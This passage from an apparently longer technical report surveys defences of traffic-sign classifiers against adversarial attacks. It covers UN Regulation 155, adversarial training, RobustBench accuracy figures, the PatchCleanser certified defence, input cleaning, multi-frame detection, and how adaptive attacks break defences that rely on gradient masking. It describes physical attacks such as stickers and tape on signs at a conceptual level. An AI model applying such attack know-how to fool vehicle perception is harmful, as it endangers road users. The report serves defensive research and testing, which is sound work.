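Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a combination of these ideas on about 500 video sequences from medium-range and long-range cameras. They combined voting over successive frames with image smoothing, a distilled model and flagging of uncertain results. The success rate of attacks fell from 37.4% to 18.2%. This is a useful improvement, but nearly half of the previously successful attacks still worked. The overall figure also doesn't show how much the voting or the second camera contributed. They left out the lidar data, so the result gives no evidence about lidar.

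### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to assess the cybersecurity risks to each type of vehicle, take proportionate measures against them and test whether the measures work. The approval authority checks the documents and runs its own tests on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has left out any threat listed in the regulation's annex or has failed to protect the vehicle against a risk it identified.

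Some forms of manipulated sensor input clearly fall within these rules. VicOne's *What is UN R155?*, a summary by a car security company, lists attacks on a vehicle's sensors among the threats to its external connections. False radio messages and satellite signals are a related concern. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a 2022 proposal to clarify how the regulation treats authentication of satellite navigation messages. A supplement adopted in June 2023 improved the regulation's examples of *spoofing*, or sending signals in someone else's name, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023).

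It is less clear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a public sign. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and altering a sign doesn't touch any component. But manufacturers must consider "other relevant threats" besides those in the annex, and published attacks on production cars are a good reason to count altered signs among them. Even then, the general requirements don't prescribe any particular defence, such as a map comparison, so a manufacturer that rated the risk as low could justify doing little about it.

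The duty to monitor cars after their sale may be more useful. Manufacturers must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, and to supply data for investigating them. A log of places where the camera and the map disagree would suit this purpose well. The EU's speed assistance rules restrict what the system may record about individual cases of speeding, but a log that omits the car's speed and the driver's identity should comply. The manufacturer could then look for road signs that many of its cars suddenly began to read differently, and ask the road authority to check them.

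## Making the classifier itself harder to fool

When an input is both authentic and adversarial, such as a real photograph of an altered traffic sign, protection has to come from the classifier or the software around it. Developers can train the model on attacks, hide parts of the picture from it, clean the input or try to detect the alteration. The object's designers can also try to make it easier to recognise.

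### Training on attacks

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep the average loss on the training examples low. *Adversarial training* looks for weights that keep it low even after an attacker has altered every example in the worst allowed way:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_w(x + d), y) ]

Here w stands for the model's weights. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimization outside them. The training program approximates the attacker's part with about ten steps of projected gradient descent for each picture. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the altered picture its correct label. Because the weights have changed, the program has to compute new perturbations for the next round.

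Adversarial training needs far more computation and data than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that with ten attack steps, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model for CIFAR-10 was trained on 300 million computer-generated images, whereas the original training set has 50,000.

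Making a classifier harder to fool usually also makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures. A network that has to withstand perturbations can't rely on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which help an ordinary network to classify.

### How accurate the best models are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy is an optimistic estimate, because a better attack might fool the model on more pictures.

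Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. The most robust model for each dataset did as follows:

| Dataset | Largest change per value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
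| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Attacks overturn about a fifth of the leading ImageNet model's correct answers (16.7 of every 78.8) and about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 leader's. Crawford and colleagues' test showed that attacks overturn nearly all of an ordinary network's correct answers, so the training clearly works. But an attacker who can choose which picture to alter will choose one from the vulnerable fifth.

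The comparison with the best undefended model overstates the accuracy lost to the defense, because that model often has a better architecture too. The robust ImageNet models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average than undefended models of the same architecture.

Progress has slowed. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% for the best-known adversarially trained model of 2018 to 65.87% for the leader in late 2020. The current leader dates from 2024, and the leaderboard in Bunzel's comparison has no newer model.

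### Whether larger models close the gap

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained ImageNet models. The smallest, with 44.5 million weights, had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, while two with nearly 200 million weights reached 60.1% and 62.3%. Size doesn't explain the whole difference, because the models also differ in architecture and the smallest had a shorter training schedule.

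Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in training data. However, the attacks were coloured masks, image corruptions and style changes, and none used gradients.

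Size alone gives little protection against gradient attacks. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of one image model on finding pictures of the same building, with pixel changes of up to 3/255. Without a defence, all three models, including the largest with 300 million weights, scored below 1.6% under every attack. Greater size seems to help mainly when developers also train the model to resist such attacks.

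Bartoldson and colleagues used models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, to estimate that this combination would raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 slowly, leveling off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The estimate assumes that training methods don't improve on those of 2024.

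In a small test, people scored about 90% on the attacked pictures. Some perturbations changed these tiny images so much that people no longer saw the original object. No classifier should therefore be expected to score 100% on this test, and the remaining gap to people is smaller than the gap to a perfect score.

Other evidence suggests that robust models still classify differently from people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* tested its geometric explanation on 18 networks. The more robust the network, the fewer dimensions there were in the set of images it confidently classified as, say, a cat. Even for the most robust networks, this set had far more dimensions than the set of natural cat pictures that people recognise.

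Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust models confidently labeled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four models used to make the pictures each matched people's choices about half the time. This is weak evidence against them, because exactly one model in each pair had to match each person's choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

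### Changes outside the limit

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the kind of perturbation used in the test. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten leaderboard models under several measures of perturbation size. Under the worst measure for each model, robust accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under the usual one, which limits the change to each input value. The ten models didn't include the current leaders, and the drop depends on how large a perturbation the testers allow under each measure.

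A sticker differs even more from the usual test. Black tape on a white sign can change a pixel by almost 255 brightness levels, about 64 times the ImageNet limit, but it changes only one part of the picture. A model that withstands tiny changes across the whole picture may still fail when one part changes a lot.

### PatchCleanser

An *adversarial patch* is a small region of an image where the attacker can set the pixels to anything. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against such patches by covering parts of the image with blank masks and comparing the resulting labels. It works with any image classifier, and for some images it provably gives the right label whatever the patch contains and wherever it is.

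If the software knew where the patch was, it could simply cover it. Because it doesn't, it tries masks in a grid of positions, arranged so that at least one of them must cover the entire patch. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions, the distance s between masks and their width m are

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a square patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, the stride s is 33 pixels and the mask width m is 64. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63, so it hides any patch that starts at or before pixel 32. The second mask starts at pixel 33, so it hides a patch that starts there. The same reasoning applies to the remaining positions and to the vertical direction. The grid has 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the picture.

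The software then works in two rounds:

1. It classifies 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label and stops.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common label and takes each copy that received a different one. It adds every mask in turn to that copy and classifies the results. If all 36 labels agree, it outputs that label and stops.
3. If no copy passes this test, it outputs the most common label from the first round.

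The proof requires the classifier to label the unpatched picture correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose a picture of a dog meets this condition, and an attacker adds a patch to make the classifier label it "cat".

At least one mask in the first round hides the patch completely. The copy with that mask looks the same as the original picture with the mask on it, so the classifier labels it "dog". If all 36 labels agree, they must therefore all be "dog".

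If the labels disagree, a copy labelled "cat" can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks will hide the patch and change the label to "dog". The copy whose first mask hid the patch will pass, because the patch stays hidden wherever the second mask goes. So if "cat" was the most common label, the software finds this copy and outputs "dog". The software reaches the third step only if "dog" was already the most common label.

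The argument holds even if the attacker knows the model, the masks and the whole procedure, so it is much stronger evidence than a test in which particular attacks failed. But checking the condition requires the correct label, which a car on the road doesn't have. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of pictures in a test set that meet the condition, and it doesn't guarantee the label of any particular sign.

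On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The best earlier certified defences had a clean accuracy of only about 55%, because they limited how much of the picture each part of the network could use. PatchCleanser's main drawback is speed. An ordinary picture usually needs one or a few rounds of 36 classifications, but the worst case needs 36 × 36 = 1,296. Using fewer masks is faster, but each has to be larger, which hides more of the object.

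Later researchers have mostly built on the same two rounds. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies the masks to intermediate results inside the network instead of to the picture, to reduce computation. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) concentrates on training the underlying classifier. The proof depends on how well that classifier copes with masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to pictures with several labels. It still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for pictures with one label, so the 2021 design has lasted unusually well for a defence in this field.

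### When the patch is larger than the mask

The proof assumes that the patch is no larger than the defender expected. A poster over a whole stop sign breaks this assumption. No mask in the grid covers the poster, so all 36 labels may be "speed limit 45", in which case the software will output that label. Larger masks don't help, because a mask that covers the poster also covers the sign and leaves nothing to classify.

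Smaller alterations can also fall outside the assumption. Ji and colleagues' edge patches cover few pixels, but they form a ring, so a square that covers the ring also covers the sign. Stop signs with two separate stickers need a version of the defence made for two patches. Xiang and colleagues analyse multiple patches and other shapes, but masking more of the picture makes it harder to classify correctly.

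Speed limit signs are a difficult case even when the patch is small. If the sign fills the picture, a 64-pixel mask covers more than a quarter of its width and can hide most of the digit that distinguishes 30 from 80. The classifier then can't be right under every pair of masks, so the proof fails for that sign. A stop sign can lose more of its image and still be recognizable, because it has a distinctive shape and four letters.

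### Cleaning the input

Software can try to remove the perturbation before classification. Compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which may include the perturbation. Denoising smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels. A defender can go further by adding enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then using a *diffusion model*, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures, to reconstruct a natural-looking picture from what is left.

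These methods are attractive because they leave the classifier unchanged. But *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (Frosio and Kautz) describes cleaning with a generative model as less effective than adversarial training, and preprocessing in general as weaker against an attacker who knows the system. A generator that reconstructs a blurred traffic sign could also add a convincing but wrong digit.

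*Dithering Defense* limits each colour value to a few levels and passes the rounding errors on to neighbouring pixels. This helped against three standard attacks, and helped larger models more than smaller ones. An attacker who accounts for the dithering when computing the adversarial input might do better.

Cleaning the input works poorly against stickers. Compression and denoising are meant to preserve whatever a person can see, including a strip of black tape on a sign. A diffusion model may also preserve the tape, because a photo of a sign with tape on it still looks natural.

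### Detecting an altered sign over many frames

A detector can instead check whether the classifier's answer is unstable. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) uses a detector called VisionGuard, which classifies the picture, changes it in a way that shouldn't affect the label, and classifies it again. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, VisionGuard reports an attack. Compressing the picture works for digital perturbations, but changing its brightness works better for stickers.

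A car sees each sign in many frames, so Kaur and colleagues extended the detector to take a majority vote over the most recent frames. They tested it on videos of traffic signs altered with the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. The more accurate the detector was on single frames, the more it gained from a vote over additional frames.

A majority vote across frames improves a detector that is usually right but makes a poor one worse. Suppose the detector's errors are independent. If it is right in 70% of frames, a vote over 11 frames is right 92% of the time. If it is right in only 40% of frames, the vote is right only 25% of the time. In practice, the same stickers appear in every frame, so the errors aren't independent and the vote helps less.

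Kaur and colleagues also assume that the software can always tell which pictures show the same sign. They report that detectors designed for digital attacks may perform poorly against physical ones, so a developer can't assume that a detector with good published results will work in a car.

### How adaptive attacks broke published defences

Many other proposed defences failed as soon as others tested them. In late 2020, RobustBench listed four published defences with a clean accuracy of about 89% to 94% and a robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%. Two of them had appeared at leading conferences. The robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, which isn't tailored to any particular defence, so the original tests must have been much too weak.

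A common reason is *gradient masking*, in which a defence hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose the defence rounds each pixel to the nearest of eight levels. A tiny change usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the picture. The model therefore looks robust in a standard test. An adaptive attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, then tests the result on the real system. If the defence makes random changes to the picture, the attacker averages over many of them, as Athalye and colleagues did with viewing angles.

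One sign of gradient masking is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so this should never happen when both attacks work properly. *Auto-ART* checks for this, among other signals, before treating a robustness figure as reliable.

The studies of broken defences that Vassilev and colleagues cite used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for each defence. Trying an adaptive attack isn't enough to show that a defence works. Several inventors had tried them on their own defences, and other people still broke many of those defences, perhaps because people who want a defence to work stop looking for weaknesses too early.

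A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows the complete system and attacks all of it at once. If the system cleans its input and has a detector, the attacker has to compute the attack through the cleaning step and fool the classifier and the detector together. The testers should also try attacks that don't use gradients, and increase ε until the attack succeeds. If accuracy stays high even when the attacker can replace the entire picture, the attack is faulty. If the target is a sign, the testers should print the altered image and photograph it under realistic conditions.

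RobustBench describes tailored attacks as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, so it uses one standard attack and restricts the kinds of model that can enter. Its figures are good for comparing adversarially trained models, but a company that adds its own cleaning step or detector would still have to commission a tailored attack.

### Redesigning the object

A road authority can choose what its signs look like but not which classifier each car uses. Frosio and Kautz reverse the usual attack by looking for a *defensive* perturbation, a small change that makes an input harder to attack. Their program adjusts the input until it can prove that the classifier will label it correctly after any further change up to a stated size.

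Frosio and Kautz tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, using a classifier already trained to resist attacks. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. Without the defensive change, such an attack could fool the classifier on at most 9.98% of the digits, and with it on at most 3.20%. Both maximums are certified, so they hold for every attack within the limit. The classifier's training was essential. When they used an ordinary classifier, attacks at this limit succeeded on every digit, with or without the defensive change.

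This version of the method needs the correct label in advance, so it is impractical for photographs but can work for signs, since the authority knows what each sign should mean. Frosio and Kautz mention road infrastructure as a possible use. They applied the idea to printed characters, adjusting the shapes of the letters while simulating the changes in perspective, contrast and blur that a camera introduces.

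Their proof covers an attacker who alters the picture between the camera and the classifier, which a message authentication code would also prevent. They didn't test attacks on the printed character itself. Earlier research on "unadversarial" objects added patterns to help models recognise the objects in bad conditions, but didn't cover attacks. So there is still little evidence that a redesigned sign would resist stickers.

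The defensive change is also hard to put into practice. It is computed for one classifier, but the cars on a road use many, and their software changes. Drivers must still be able to read the sign, and its design is usually fixed by law. McAfee's single strip of tape worked because a 3 needs little change to resemble an 8, so a simpler defense might be worth testing first, such as digits that differ more from one another.

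### How far to rely on a robust model

It is easy to argue from the figures against relying on robustness. Changes of 4/255 make the best ImageNet model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right, the certified defence fails against a large enough poster, and many of the other defences have failed under closer examination. Adversarial training may also cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose, as in the example with the map, that someone has altered 1 speed limit sign in 100,000. If the robust model is 2 percentage points less accurate on ordinary signs, it will misread about 2,000 more ordinary signs for every altered sign the car passes.

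That calculation ignores that some errors do more harm than others. An attacker can choose the junction where a wrong label does the most harm, and can make the same sign fool many cars. Ordinary errors are more scattered, and combining several frames removes some of them. A developer can also reduce the loss of accuracy by combining an ordinary model with a robust one. On CIFAR-10, one such hybrid came within 4.27 percentage points of the best undefended model, closer than any of the other 97 models that Bunzel compared at the 8/255 limit.

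The better argument for robustness is that a car on a public road has few other ways to check a sign. Maps don't show this morning's roadworks, most signs don't send a cryptographically signed message, and lidar can't read a number. The car then has to rely on the sign's appearance, and a model that one strip of tape can mislead does this badly. Berghoff and colleagues describe such defences as a last line, which fits here because the earlier lines may be missing on a road with temporary signs.

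Most published robustness figures concern faint changes spread over the whole picture, the kind of attack that matters least for traffic signs. Authentication can stop an intruder from adding these changes after the camera has recorded the sign, and a camera will often fail to pick them up if they are printed on the sign itself. They remain a threat where the attacker uploads the file, as on a website that filters pictures, and adversarial training is most clearly useful there. A car manufacturer would learn more from testing its own system against printed stickers and posters, made by people who know how the system works, than from a high place on the leaderboard. Even if the system does well in such tests, the car should be designed so that one misread sign can't cause a crash.
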